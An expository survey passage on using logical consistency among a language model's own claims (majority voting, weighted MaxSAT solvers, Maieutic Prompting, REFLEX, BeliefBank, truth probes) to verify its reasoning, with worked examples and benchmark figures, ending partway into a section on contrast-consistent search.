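# Using logical consistency between a language model's own claims to verify its reasoning

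## How a model's claims are scored against one another

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually choosing each one partly at random according to the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Asking the same question twice can therefore produce two different lines of reasoning, and their claims often contradict each other. Since about 2021, researchers have developed methods that use these contradictions. The methods treat each claim, or each whole solution, as a variable that is true or false, link the variables by logical rules, and search for the truth values that best fit both the rules and the model's own confidence. Researchers then use these values to score solutions or to weight them in a vote.

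These methods are appealing because nobody has to supply correct answers. But the claims come from the model, and so does most of the evidence about which of them are true. If a model makes the same mistake every time, there is no contradiction to find. The main open question about these methods is therefore how well the scores indicate which claims are true.

### Sampling, voting and verifying

A model's chain of thought, or reasoning chain, is the series of steps it writes out before its final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a parking lot that has 3 cars when 2 more arrive. A model that answers directly writes only 5, while one that uses a chain of thought first writes that there are 3 cars, that 2 arrive, and that 3 + 2 = 5. Each of these statements is an intermediate claim, which someone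 could check by itself. A candidate solution is one sampled chain together with its final answer.

The simplest thing to do with many candidate solutions is majority voting. Sample $m$ of them, read off the final answers $a_1, \ldots, a_m$, and return the most common one:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Wang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, with Google's PaLM model. A single chain gave the right answer 56.5% of the time, and a vote among 40 chains did so 74.4% of the time. They called the method "self-consistency", but Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use that term for any relation that ought to hold among a model's answers, such as giving the same reply to two phrasings of a question. Logical consistency is the absence of contradiction among a set of claims under stated rules, and majority voting does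 not check for it. Forty solutions can agree on the final answer while their intermediate claims contradict one another. Logically consistent claims can also be false, as are "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is not the capital of Australia", which do not contradict each other.

Voting works when a model's wrong answers are spread out enough that the right answer is the most common one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains that as the number of samples grows, the vote settles on whatever answer the model gives most often, even if that answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote among a thousand samples is almost certainly wrong, which makes it less reliable than a single sample.

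There is some evidence that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers coincide more often. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match in Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning mode a user can switch on and off without changing the weights. The rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons (two model sizes, five benchmarks). For the 8-billion-parameter version on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. This harms voting less than the increase suggests, because reasoning also made the model wrong less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right shrank by a factor of 2.7.

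What could a better way of choosing gain? The usual yardstick is pass@N, the share of questions for which at least one of N sampled solutions is correct. A method that only selects among the N solutions cannot beat it. If each sample is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then pass@N for that question is $1-(1-p)^N$, but plugging in an estimate of $p$ from a limited number of samples gives a figure that is too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) therefore uses a different estimate. Draw $n \ge N$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out the chance that N samples taken from this pool without replacement include at least one of them:

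$$\widehat{\text{pass@}N} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{N} \Big/ \binom{n}{N}$$

With 2 correct solutions out of 10, this puts pass@5 at 0.78, where the simple formula with $p = 0.2$ gives 0.67.

The gap between pass@N and the vote can be very large. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that pass@N kept rising as the number of samples grew over four orders of magnitude, while majority voting plateaued beyond several hundred samples. Bay and Yearick analyzed a released log of 256 attempts per problem on MATH-500 by Llama-3.2-1B, a small, weak model. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45%. The gap should be smaller for a stronger model on this benchmark. On any problem set hard enough to leave a gap, a selection method can improve on the vote by picking correct answers that the vote misses.

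A verifier is any procedure that scores whether a solution or a step is correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K and trained a verifier for it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They had one model write 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the mark. At test time, the second model ranks 100 new solutions to a problem, and the top-ranked one becomes the answer. This beat ordinary fine-tuning once there was enough training data, but it had two weaknesses that recur with other verifiers. The training marks count a solution as correct even if it reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning. Also, with a 6-billion-parameter model, ranking more than about 400 solutions made the results worse, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to the growing risk of including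 a wrong solution that the verifier wrongly ranks highly.

*Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) uses the term "outcome verification" for a check on the final answer. Process verification checks each step of the chain, and it usually needs labelled steps, which are slow and expensive to make. In self-verification, the model judges its own output. Methods based on logical consistency are mostly a kind of self-verification in which the model still supplies the judgments, but rules about how the claims relate can overturn some of them.

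### The common recipe

The methods differ a good deal in detail, but most of them go through the same four steps.

1. Choose the variables. They can be single claims, as in *Maieutic Prompting* (2022), or the steps of a chain, or whole candidate solutions, as in LOVER, a method that scores solutions by logical rules.
2. Get a score for each variable from the model: a number for how strongly the model's output or internal state points to "true".
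3. State the rules that link the variables, also known as constraints. "These two claims cannot both be true" is one, and "if this claim is true, so is that one" is another. Sometimes the task itself supplies them. In other cases a second model reads pairs of claims and guesses how they relate, and then the rules can be wrong too.
4. Find the assignment of truth values that fits the scores and the rules best, or compute for each claim the probability that it is true.

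ConCoRD, the method in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022), chooses among candidate answers to a batch of questions. The answering model scores each answer, and a second model scores how well pairs of answers go together. A solver then looks for the highest-scoring combination in which exactly one answer per question is marked true.

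That "exactly one" rule is a hard constraint, which every acceptable assignment must satisfy. The scores for pairs are soft constraints, which an assignment may break, with a penalty. Similarly, a staff rota can't give one person two shifts at the same time, but it can ignore a request for mornings off if necessary. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) applies the same division to scheduling and robotics problems.

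With every soft constraint given a weight, the search for the best assignment becomes a standard problem in computer science, weighted MaxSAT (for "maximum satisfiability"). Write $x$ for an assignment of true or false to every variable, and $w_j$ for the weight of statement $j$. The task is to find

$$\max_x \sum_j w_j \cdot \mathbb{1}[x \text{ satisfies statement } j]$$

subject to any hard constraints. Many solvers minimise the total weight of the broken statements, which comes to the same thing because the weights have a fixed sum. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) has a small example from the cleaning of databases. A set of candidate facts about Bob Dylan includes a Nobel Prize in Physics, with weight 0.3, and the statement that Dylan is a scientist, with weight 0.1. Giving up both costs 0.4 and leaves the rest free of contradiction.

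*Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021) applies this to a language model by turning the model's answers into soft constraints. If the model accepts "a poodle is a dog" with confidence 0.9, that sentence becomes a constraint with weight 0.9. A rule such as "if a poodle is a dog, it has a tail" is another constraint, with weight 0.8. The solver has no other information about poodles.

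### Canberra and Sydney

Suppose a model produces the claims "Canberra is the capital of Australia", with weight 0.9, and "Sydney is the capital of Australia", with weight 0.6. The rule that they cannot both be true has weight 0.8. Each claim can be assigned true or false, which gives four possible assignments. An assignment's score is the sum of the weights of the claims and rules it satisfies.

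| Assignment | Canberra | Sydney | Not both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Only Canberra true | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Only Sydney true | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Neither true | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The highest total is 1.7, so the solver drops Sydney. If we swap the two belief weights, so that Sydney has 0.9 and Canberra 0.6, "only Sydney" gets 1.7 and the solver drops Canberra instead. Both results remove the contradiction, but which claim survives depends entirely on the model's beliefs, because the rule is symmetric and contains no information about Australia.

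The weight of the rule matters too. Keeping both claims scores higher than keeping only Canberra whenever the weight on Sydney is larger than the weight on the rule. With the original beliefs and a rule weight of 0.5 instead of 0.8, "both true" still gets 1.5, "only Canberra" gets 1.4, and the contradiction stays. Someone therefore has to decide how heavily to weight rules relative to beliefs. *BeliefBank* (2021) sets this balance by multiplying the model's confidences by a factor $\lambda$, fitted on a separate part of the data, so the method depends slightly on outside information.

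With only two claims and one rule, the method seems pointless, since the solver just keeps the claim with the higher score. It can help when there are more claims. Suppose the model wrongly favors Sydney, at 0.9, over Canberra, at 0.6, and "not both" is a hard constraint. We then add the claim "the federal parliament sits in Canberra" with weight 0.7, and the rule "if the federal parliament sits in Canberra, Canberra is the capital" with weight 0.8. Accepting Canberra and the claim about parliament scores 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.1. The highest score with Sydney comes from rejecting the claim about parliament, which keeps the new rule satisfied and gives 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. The solver therefore chooses Canberra, although the model's direct belief was wrong. Methods of this kind rest on the hope that a mistaken belief will often conflict with other things the model gets right.

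The same mechanism can also strengthen a wrong answer. If the extra claim is instead "the federal parliament sits in Sydney", with the same weight and the matching rule, Sydney scores 2.4 against 1.4 for Canberra. Its lead is 1.0, up from 0.3 without the extra claim. The totals alone can't distinguish this case from the good one. The difference depends on whether the model's errors are isolated or consistent with one another, which the solver can't determine.

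### Probabilities instead of a single best assignment

A MaxSAT solver returns one assignment without showing how close the others came. The alternative is to give every assignment a probability. A claim's marginal probability is then the sum of the probabilities of all the assignments in which it is true. One common method uses the same weights and makes an assignment's probability proportional to $e^{\text{total}}$. In the original Canberra example, this gives Canberra a marginal probability of 0.61 and Sydney 0.53. The best assignment makes Sydney false, but weights this small favor that assignment only weakly. Sydney is still slightly more likely true than false because the soft rule leaves a probability of 0.28 that both claims are true.

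Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FactReasoner*, use the probabilistic version to check long answers against retrieved texts such as Wikipedia pages. Each claim in the answer is a true/false variable, and so is each text. Every variable, and every related pair of variables, has a factor, a small table of numbers, and the probability of an assignment $x$ is the normalised product of the factors:

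$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_j f_j(x)$$

A claim starts with a probability of 0.5, meaning no opinion, and a retrieved text starts at 0.99. In the worked example, one text supports the claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. Summing over the possible states of the two texts gives 0.800 × 0.108 = 0.086 for "claim true" and 0.206 × 0.900 = 0.185 for "claim false" (omitting the 0.5 common to both). Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives the claim a probability of 0.32. Adding a third text that contradicts the second raises this to 0.59, although the third text has no direct bearing on the claim.

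On 157 biographies with human labels, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, FactReasoner reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, from 0 to 1) of 0.83. The best methods that only asked the same model about each claim reached 0.73. When a much smaller model judged which texts support or contradict which claims, FactReasoner's score fell to 0.53, so sound inference did not make up for errors in those judgments. However, FactReasoner takes its evidence from outside the answering model, and its starting value of 0.5 deliberately leaves out that model's confidence in its claims, which the consistency methods mostly rely on.

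### Where the scores come from

There are three usual places to look for that confidence, and they do not always agree.

One way to score a claim is to ask the model whether it is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) show a model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and record the probability the model gives to "True", which they call P(True). For models of up to 52 billion parameters, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and larger models did better. With a few worked examples in the prompt it was also well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers with a P(True) around 0.8 were correct. Calibration was worse without examples. This matters to a solver that adds up the scores, because if they are all inflated, the model's beliefs can outweigh the rules that should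 correct them. Kadavath and colleagues also found that models tend to rate their own samples as more plausible, which is a problem when those samples are what needs checking. Showing the model several of its other answers before asking about one of them helped.

Another way to score a claim is to use the model's internal activations. At each layer and token, a model computes a vector of activations called a hidden state. A small classifier called a probe can learn to predict a property of the text from these vectors. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) trains probes on 80% of a set of true and false statements and tests them on the rest. Accuracy is highest in the middle layers. One of the simplest probes that works reasonably well subtracts the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones, then scores a new statement by how far its hidden state lies in the resulting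 direction.

Hidden states are attractive because a model may encode the correct answer internally while writing a wrong one, according to a finding by Orgad and colleagues reported in *Not One Belief* (2026). If so, the model's internal knowledge, meaning what its probabilities or hidden states indicate about a claim without outside evidence, goes beyond what it writes. But Orgad and colleagues also found that truth probes carry over poorly from one dataset to another. A probe can also learn the classification task from its training examples and reveal little about what the model represents. And an ordinary probe must be trained on statements with known truth values, which loses part of the advantage of not needing correct answers.

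The last source is the likelihood of the text, the probability the model gives to a solution it has written. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens punishes length. At an average of 0.9 per token, a solution of 50 tokens has a likelihood of about 0.005 and one of 100 tokens about 0.00003. So researchers usually take the geometric mean over the $K$ tokens $t_1, \ldots, t_K$:

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(t_k \mid \text{question}, t_1, \ldots, t_{k-1})\right)$$

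Weighting each solution's vote by its normalised likelihood takes little extra compute, since the model computes the probabilities anyway, but the likelihood is not very informative. When Wang and colleagues tried this with PaLM on GSM8K, accuracy was 74.1%, against 74.4% for the unweighted vote, because the model gave nearly the same normalised likelihood to right and wrong solutions.

A higher likelihood can predict that an answer is wrong. Althoubi measured the log-probability of the final answer alone in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. Higher values predicted correct answers with reasoning turned off but errors with reasoning turned on, even though the weights were the same. A solver using this score with reasoning on would favour the wrong solutions. Determining whether a higher score predicts correct answers or errors for a given model and setting requires a set of questions with known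 answers.

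## Maieutic Prompting and REFLEX, which resolve contradictions with a solver

The idea of having a model write a web of claims and using a solver to resolve the contradictions among them goes back to *Maieutic Prompting* (2022) and REFLEX (2023). Maieutic Prompting used an early version of GPT-3, and REFLEX used an 11-billion-parameter T5 model. Both models are so far behind current ones that the scores mean little now, but the comparisons within each paper are still useful. Maieutic Prompting beat majority voting by 9 to 15 percentage points. REFLEX removed most of the contradictions among its model's claims, but accuracy hardly changed.

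### Reasons for both answers

Maieutic Prompting decides whether a statement $Q$ is true. The name refers to Socrates, who questioned people until he exposed a contradiction in their views.

Maieutic prompting starts by having the model explain why each answer would be correct. Given "War cannot have a tie? True, because", the model continued with "In a context of war, there's always a victor and a loser". The method then prompts it again with "False, because" to get a reason for the opposite answer. An ordinary chain of thought usually supports only one answer. When the model wrote its explanations without being given an answer to explain, accuracy on the benchmark Com2Sense fell from 72.5% to 68.4%.

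Next, the method prompts the model to judge whether each reason is true and, separately, whether its negation is true. The negation can simply be the same sentence with "It is wrong to say that" in front. If the model accepts one and rejects the other, the reason has logical integrity. Many claims fail this test. GPT-3 accepted both "One is a number that comes before zero" and "One is a number that comes after zero", so a solver can't use its answer about either one.

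If a reason lacks logical integrity, the model has to explain both why it is true and why it is false, and the method tests these new reasons in the same way. This produces a tree with $Q$ at the root. A branch stops growing when it reaches a claim with logical integrity. Once the tree is two levels deep, the method removes any branch that still ends in a claim without logical integrity. With three reasons per side on the first level and one per side on the second, a tree has at most 6 + 12 = 18 claims besides $Q$.

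Each claim $E$ at the end of a surviving branch gets a belief weight, computed from the probabilities the model gives to "True" for the claim and for its negation:

$$w_E = \frac{p(\text{True} \mid E) - p(\text{True} \mid \neg E)}{p(\text{True} \mid E) + p(\text{True} \mid \neg E)}$$

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a weight of 0.8, while 0.9 and 0.6 give only 0.2. If the weight is negative, the model gives the negation a higher probability of being true, and the constraint is then "not $E$". Unlike the plain P(True) score, this formula partly corrects for a model's tendency to label any statement true.

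The method also needs rules that link the claims. A reason the model gave for "True" becomes the rule "if $E$, then $Q$", and a reason for "False" becomes "if $E$, then not $Q$". In the basic version, the weight of the rule depends on how much more likely the model is to write $E$ after the answer $A$ it was meant to support than after the opposite answer:

$$w_{E,Q,A} = \frac{p(E \mid Q, A)}{p(E \mid Q, A) + p(E \mid Q, \neg A)}$$

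A weighted MaxSAT solver then looks for the truth values, including one for $Q$, that maximise the total weight of the satisfied beliefs and rules.

### Captain Kirk

*Maieutic Prompting* illustrates this with the statement "Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars", for which a model generates the explanation "False, because Captain Kirk is a character in Star Trek". This gives two constraints, the claim that Kirk is a Star Trek character and the rule that if he is, he is not part of Star Wars. Suppose each has weight 0.8. Accepting the Star Trek claim and rejecting the Star Wars statement satisfies both constraints and scores 1.6. Every other combination of truth values satisfies only one and scores 0.8, so the answer is "false".

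The method also collects reasons for "True", and some of these will be bad. Suppose the model writes "True, because Captain Kirk commands a starship". The claim is correct, with a belief weight of 0.9, but it doesn't show that Kirk is in Star Wars. The model is still slightly more likely to write it after "True" than after "False", so the rule gets a weight of 0.6. The middle column gives the totals for the four best assignments.

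| Assignment | Rules weighted by likelihood | Rules from an entailment model |
|---|---|---|
| Star Wars false, both reasons accepted | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Star Wars true, both reasons accepted | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Star Wars true, Star Trek claim rejected | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Star Wars false, starship claim rejected | 2.2 | 1.8 |

The solver still gets the right answer, but only by 0.2, partly because the likelihood formula gives weight to irrelevant reasons. A reason that has no bearing on $Q$ should be about equally likely after either answer, so its rule gets a weight of about 0.5 when it should get none.

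The full version of the method replaces these rules with ones from a separate entailment model, a small classifier that predicts whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Each implication or contradiction it finds becomes a rule with weight 1. If it labels the Star Trek claim as contradicting the Star Wars statement and the starship claim as neutral, the right-hand column gives the totals, and the lead grows to 0.8. The entailment model can also compare claims on different branches, which the likelihood formula can't do.

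### The results with GPT-3

The benchmarks were three sets of true-or-false statements. Com2Sense and CSQA 2.0 test common sense with statements designed to mislead models, and CREAK mixes common sense with facts about particular people and things. These are the accuracies on the development sets, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Direct answer | Majority voting | Maieutic Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
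| Com2Sense | 58.1 | 61.4 | 72.5 |
| CSQA 2.0 | 54.1 | 60.8 | 69.5 |
| CREAK | 60.3 | 70.5 | 85.2 |

Majority voting used 20 explanations per statement, more than the 18 claims in the largest possible tree, so maieutic prompting's advantage didn't come from generating more explanations. On CREAK, a method that has the model write down relevant knowledge first did better than voting, reaching 75.4%. All the methods' settings were tuned on these same development sets, which could have inflated the results, but maieutic prompting's scores on the test sets were similar, at 75.0%, 68.3% and 85.3%.

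Com2Sense also pairs each statement with a near-copy that has the opposite answer, and Maieutic Prompting did especially well on these pairs. UnifiedQA-3B, a model trained on the task, got 71.3% of single test statements right but got both statements right in only 51.3% of pairs. Maieutic Prompting got 75.0% of single statements and 68.7% of pairs right, so when it got one statement right, it usually got the counterpart right too.

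A good part of the method's gain came from the entailment model rather than from GPT-3's own claims. When the likelihood formula replaced the entailment model, accuracy on Com2Sense dropped from 72.5% to 65.6%. That is about 28 of the 402 questions in the development set, and more than half of the method's lead over majority voting. The entailment model was RoBERTa, trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled by people, to predict whether one sentence follows from another. *Maieutic Prompting* describes the method as fully unsupervised, which is true only in the sense that it needs no labelled answers to the questions.

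The remaining 4 points are some evidence that a model's claims can be used to correct each other without outside help, although they amount to only about 17 questions. Questioning the reasons seems to be essential, since trees with a single level, which contain no reasons for the reasons, scored 61.3%, the same as voting. A third level did not raise the score, which the paper attributes to the explanations drifting off topic.

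Six language researchers also rated the claims that the solver had accepted as true, for 50 questions that the method answered correctly and 50 that it got wrong. They gave full marks for factuality only if every accepted claim was factual. Even for the questions the method got wrong, 42% of the accepted explanations were fully factual, and 23% led clearly to the right answer. According to the paper, many of these questions had no clear-cut answer, so the answer key may be wrong for some of them. Where the key was right, the method must have gone wrong in the step from the claims to the answer. Checking that the accepted claims are true and consistent would not have caught either kind of mistake.

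### REFLEX and its belief graphs

Maieutic Prompting does not check whether the model accepts the rules. GPT-3 might give the starship as a reason and then answer "no" if asked whether commanding a starship puts someone in Star Wars. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord et al., 2023) presented REFLEX, which queries the model about the rules as well as the claims. REFLEX counts a claim as one of the model's beliefs if the model answers "yes" when asked whether it is true.

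REFLEX turns every option of a multiple-choice question into a statement. For "Which animal gives live birth?", with the options giraffe and spider, the T5 model rated both statements true and gave the spider the higher confidence. REFLEX then prompts the model for premises that would together prove each statement. The model generated "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal" for the giraffe, and "rodents give live birth" and "a spider is a rodent" for the spider. The model also rates each premise and whether the premises imply the conclusion. REFLEX then looks for premises for those premises, up to five levels down.

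For every statement, REFLEX also adds its negation and a soft rule that exactly one of the two is true. It adds a hard rule that at least one answer option is true and a soft rule that at most one is. The resulting network, called a belief graph, has more than 350 nodes and 80 constraints for an average question.

The solver can now change its mind about claims and disregard rules, but both have a price. Changing the truth value of statement $s$ costs $c_s$, the model's confidence in its original judgment, and breaking rule $r$ costs $c_r$, the confidence in the rule. The solver finds the cheapest set of changes:

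$$\min \left( \sum_{s \text{ flipped}} c_s + \sum_{r \text{ broken}} c_r \right)$$

This is the cost-minimising form of weighted MaxSAT.

One test question was about what happens when you heat ice, and the right answer was that it leaves a puddle. The model rejected this answer, although it accepted that heating ice melts it, that melting results in a puddle, and that the answer follows from these two statements. It also rejected the statement that heating ice will *not* leave a puddle. Suppose the penalty is 0.3 for flipping the model's judgment of the right answer, 0.7 for breaking the inference rule, and 1.1 for breaking the rule about negations. Keeping every judgment breaks both rules, for a total penalty of 1.8. Flipping the one judgment satisfies both rules for a penalty of 0.3, so REFLEX accepts the puddle answer and gets the question right.

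Kassner and colleagues computed the penalties by rescaling the model's raw confidences, which cluster near 0 and 1, with the formula $e^{k(c-1)}$, where $c$ is the raw confidence and $k$ takes different values for claims and for the various rules. With their settings, the penalty for flipping a claim with a raw confidence of 0.9 is 0.41, while the penalty for breaking an inference rule with the same confidence is only about 0.03. At a confidence of 0.99, the penalties are 0.91 and 0.71. An inference rule therefore has almost no influence unless the model is nearly certain of it.

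The solver took less than a millisecond per question. Most of the time went to building the graph, which took about two seconds per model call.

### Why consistency rose and accuracy did not

To measure consistency, Kassner and colleagues took all the rules whose premises the system accepted and counted how many of the conclusions it accepted too. They compared the T5 model with and without REFLEX on three sets of science questions, with these results in per cent:

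| Test set | Questions | Consistency without | Consistency with | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OBQA | 500 | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

Consistency rose by 8 to 11 points. The number of correct answers rose by about two on EntailmentBank and five on OBQA, and fell by about two on QuaRTz. Kassner and colleagues chose the settings using a separate part of EntailmentBank, where accuracy rose from 78.6% to 81.8%. The gain on the EntailmentBank test questions was only half a point, which suggests that the larger gain came mostly from fitting the settings to questions with known answers.

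The rise in consistency is not very surprising, because the solver is designed to reduce the penalty for broken rules, and the measure counts broken rules. Consistency would have risen even if every repair had replaced a true belief with a false one.

The rule about negations improved consistency the most. Removing it lowered consistency on the development set from 96.1% to 90.4%, while removing the inference rules lowered it only to 93.8%. As with the rule that Canberra and Sydney can't both be the capital, which of the two claims is kept depends on the model's confidence. With REFLEX's settings, the penalty for breaking the rule is 1.1 and the penalty for flipping a claim is at most 1, so the solver flips the less confident claim unless a flip causes conflicts elsewhere in the graph.

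That adds little to what the T5 model could already do. Without REFLEX, it answered a question by taking the option with the highest confidence, so it never gave two answers at once even when it rated both as true. Removing the contradiction between "giraffes give live birth" and "spiders give live birth" makes the beliefs more consistent, but it improves accuracy only if the solver replaces a wrong answer with the right one. Many of the other repairs concern claims several steps away from any option and may not affect the answer.

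When the solver does change an answer, the new answer can be worse. Asked which type of water reservoir could always provide fresh water, the model correctly rejected river deltas. But it was very confident that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir, and that a water reservoir could always provide fresh water. The solver resolved the contradiction by accepting river deltas, because that change had the lowest penalty. This example has the same structure as the puddle case, but its premises are false instead of true.

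Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, the model had failed to produce an important rule. For example, REFLEX chose "a lung" when asked which organ a human cannot survive losing, because the graph did not contain the fact that people have two. In another 30% or so, the model had false beliefs that the rest of the graph did not outweigh. In about 10%, the model produced bad rules, such as one concluding that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour because breathing is a kind of movement and some people don't mind not moving for an hour. A better solver would not fix any of these errors, because the graph is already incomplete or wrong before the solver starts.

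A measure of consistency can also reward a system for not believing much. If a system rejects every claim, no rule has accepted premises, so it breaks none of them. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) describes the same problem with tests that compare a claim with its negation. It defines the violation as

$$v = \max(0,\; p(\varphi) + p(\neg\varphi) - 1)$$

where $p(\varphi)$ is the probability that the model affirms $\varphi$. A model that gives 0.9 to a claim and 0.3 to its negation has a violation of 0.2. One that gives 0.1 to each has a violation of zero, although it has no opinion to speak of. The paper therefore reports the sum $p(\varphi) + p(\neg\varphi)$ alongside the violation, as a measure of how far the model commits itself. Logical integrity, as Maieutic Prompting defines it, is stricter in this respect, since the model has to accept one side and reject the other.

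### Rules from outside the model

Two earlier systems did raise accuracy along with consistency, and both took their rules from outside the answering model. *BeliefBank* used 2,612 rules about everyday concepts, drawn from two existing databases and partly filtered by hand. On simple facts about animals and plants, its solver raised a question-answering model's F1 score from 69 to 86 and its consistency from about 72% to about 95%.

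However, the conditions favoured the method. The model accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For instance, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. Rules that make certain categories mutually exclusive are very good at catching this kind of mistake. Also, annotators labelled only some of the test statements directly and derived the other labels from the rules, so a system that obeyed the rules was bound to look more accurate.

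Even with rules of this quality, the solver sometimes made mistakes. It replaced the correct belief that a rat is not a cat with its opposite, because weak hints, such as rats having tails and catching mice, together outweighed the rule against it. *BeliefBank* also suggested asking the model for the rules instead of collecting them by hand, but warned that this could add noise. REFLEX comes close to testing that suggestion.

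ConCoRD, from *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, got its rules from a separate entailment model, as Maieutic Prompting did. On the BeliefBank facts, it raised the F1 score of the smaller of two models from 0.83 to 0.91 and consistency from 0.84 to 0.92. Using the hand-gathered rules instead raised consistency further, to 0.93, but lowered F1 to 0.86. The higher consistency is to be expected, since consistency here meant agreement with those hand-gathered rules.

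These results suggest that a solver improves accuracy when the rules contain information that the model lacks or fails to use. Other differences between the experiments weaken this evidence, though. BeliefBank and ConCoRD worked on yes-or-no facts with models that often contradicted themselves, which left more to repair, while REFLEX worked on multiple-choice questions with a model that was already about 87% consistent. Nobody ran REFLEX with rules from an outside judge, which would have been the most direct test.

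### Newer models and certified answers

More recent work shows the same gap between the two measures. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) tested five open models from 2024 and 2025 on sets of related questions, each set about one short case, such as a schedule with limited room capacity. For each question, the model had to decide whether the case entailed a statement, contradicted it or left it open. The system translated every answer into formal logic, and a solver checked it against the case and the earlier answers. When the solver found a conflict, it identified a small group of incompatible statements, and the model got up to two attempts to revise its answers.

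For DeepSeek-R1, the solver method raised the share of question sets with no contradictions from 0.56 to 0.94. It also raised accuracy on single questions from 0.80 to 0.85, but majority voting over 20 chains of thought reached 0.86, and a single chain per question reached 0.84. On all five models, voting was one point more accurate than the solver method but far less consistent. The solver method also took only a little over half as long as voting, so it is the better choice for someone who needs consistent answers.

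Accuracy didn't rise more, even though the facts of the case came from outside the model, because the solver only checked whether an answer was compatible with the case. If the case contains nothing about whether Ann has a key, the correct answer is that the case leaves it open. But "Ann has a key" and "Ann has no key" are both compatible with the case, so a model that wrongly picks either one passes the check.

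*LogicVault* uses a similar loop of checking and revising, but keeps the model's earlier answers in a permanent store, much as BeliefBank did.

In these systems, the model helps repair the contradictions. In *Certified Coherent Reasoning for LLMs via Weighted MaxSAT and Belief-Revision Geometry* (ICLR 2026), the model supplies several candidate answers to each question and a preference score for each answer. The solver returns the set of answers with the highest total preference among those that satisfy all the logical rules, which are hard constraints here. It also produces a certificate that lets another program confirm that the answers are consistent and, optionally, that no consistent set scores higher.

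The paper measures what this costs with the "coherence gap", the amount of log-preference that the system gives up to reach consistency. If $s(y)$ is the total log-preference for a set of answers $y$, we can write it as

$$\text{gap} = \max_{y} s(y) - \max_{y \text{ consistent}} s(y)$$

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to "whales are mammals", 0.8 to "all mammals breathe air" and 0.6 to "whales do not breathe air". If we treat the answers as independent, this combination has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432, but the three claims contradict each other. The most probable consistent combination changes the third answer to "whales breathe air" and has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288. The gap in log probability between the two combinations is ln(0.432/0.288), or about 0.41. A second measure, the repair distance, is the number of answers that have to change, here one.

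Now suppose the model assigns a much higher confidence, 0.95, to the false claim "whales do not breathe air". The best consistent set then keeps this claim and rejects "all mammals breathe air". The gap grows to about 1.39, and the solver can still certify the result, although two of the three answers are now wrong.

The paper also has a probabilistic version, which looks for the distribution over consistent answer sets that is closest to the model's own, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the usual form of this problem, the solution discards the inconsistent answer sets and scales up the probabilities of the others until they sum to 1. This raises the probability that whales breathe air from 0.40 to 0.70 in the first whale example, but only from 0.05 to 0.16 in the second.

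A large gap shows that the model's preferred answers conflict with the rules, so at least one of those answers is wrong if the rules are right. A small gap is harder to interpret because false answers can be consistent with each other. For example, if a model answers that whales are fish, that no fish breathes air, and that whales don't breathe air, its gap is zero.

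## Contrast-consistent search, which looks for truth in hidden states

Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, and this rule improved REFLEX's consistency more than any other. REFLEX applied it to the model's written judgments, whereas contrast-consistent search applies it to hidden states by looking for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to find what a model represents as true even when it writes something false, for example because it has learned to imitate people who share a misconception.

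### Training a probe without answers

The method starts from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" For each question, the researcher writes one text that answers "Yes", $x^+$, and one that answers "No", $x^-$, then runs the model on each and records its hidden state at the last token. One of the two texts is true and the other false, but the researcher trains the probe without labels showing which is which.

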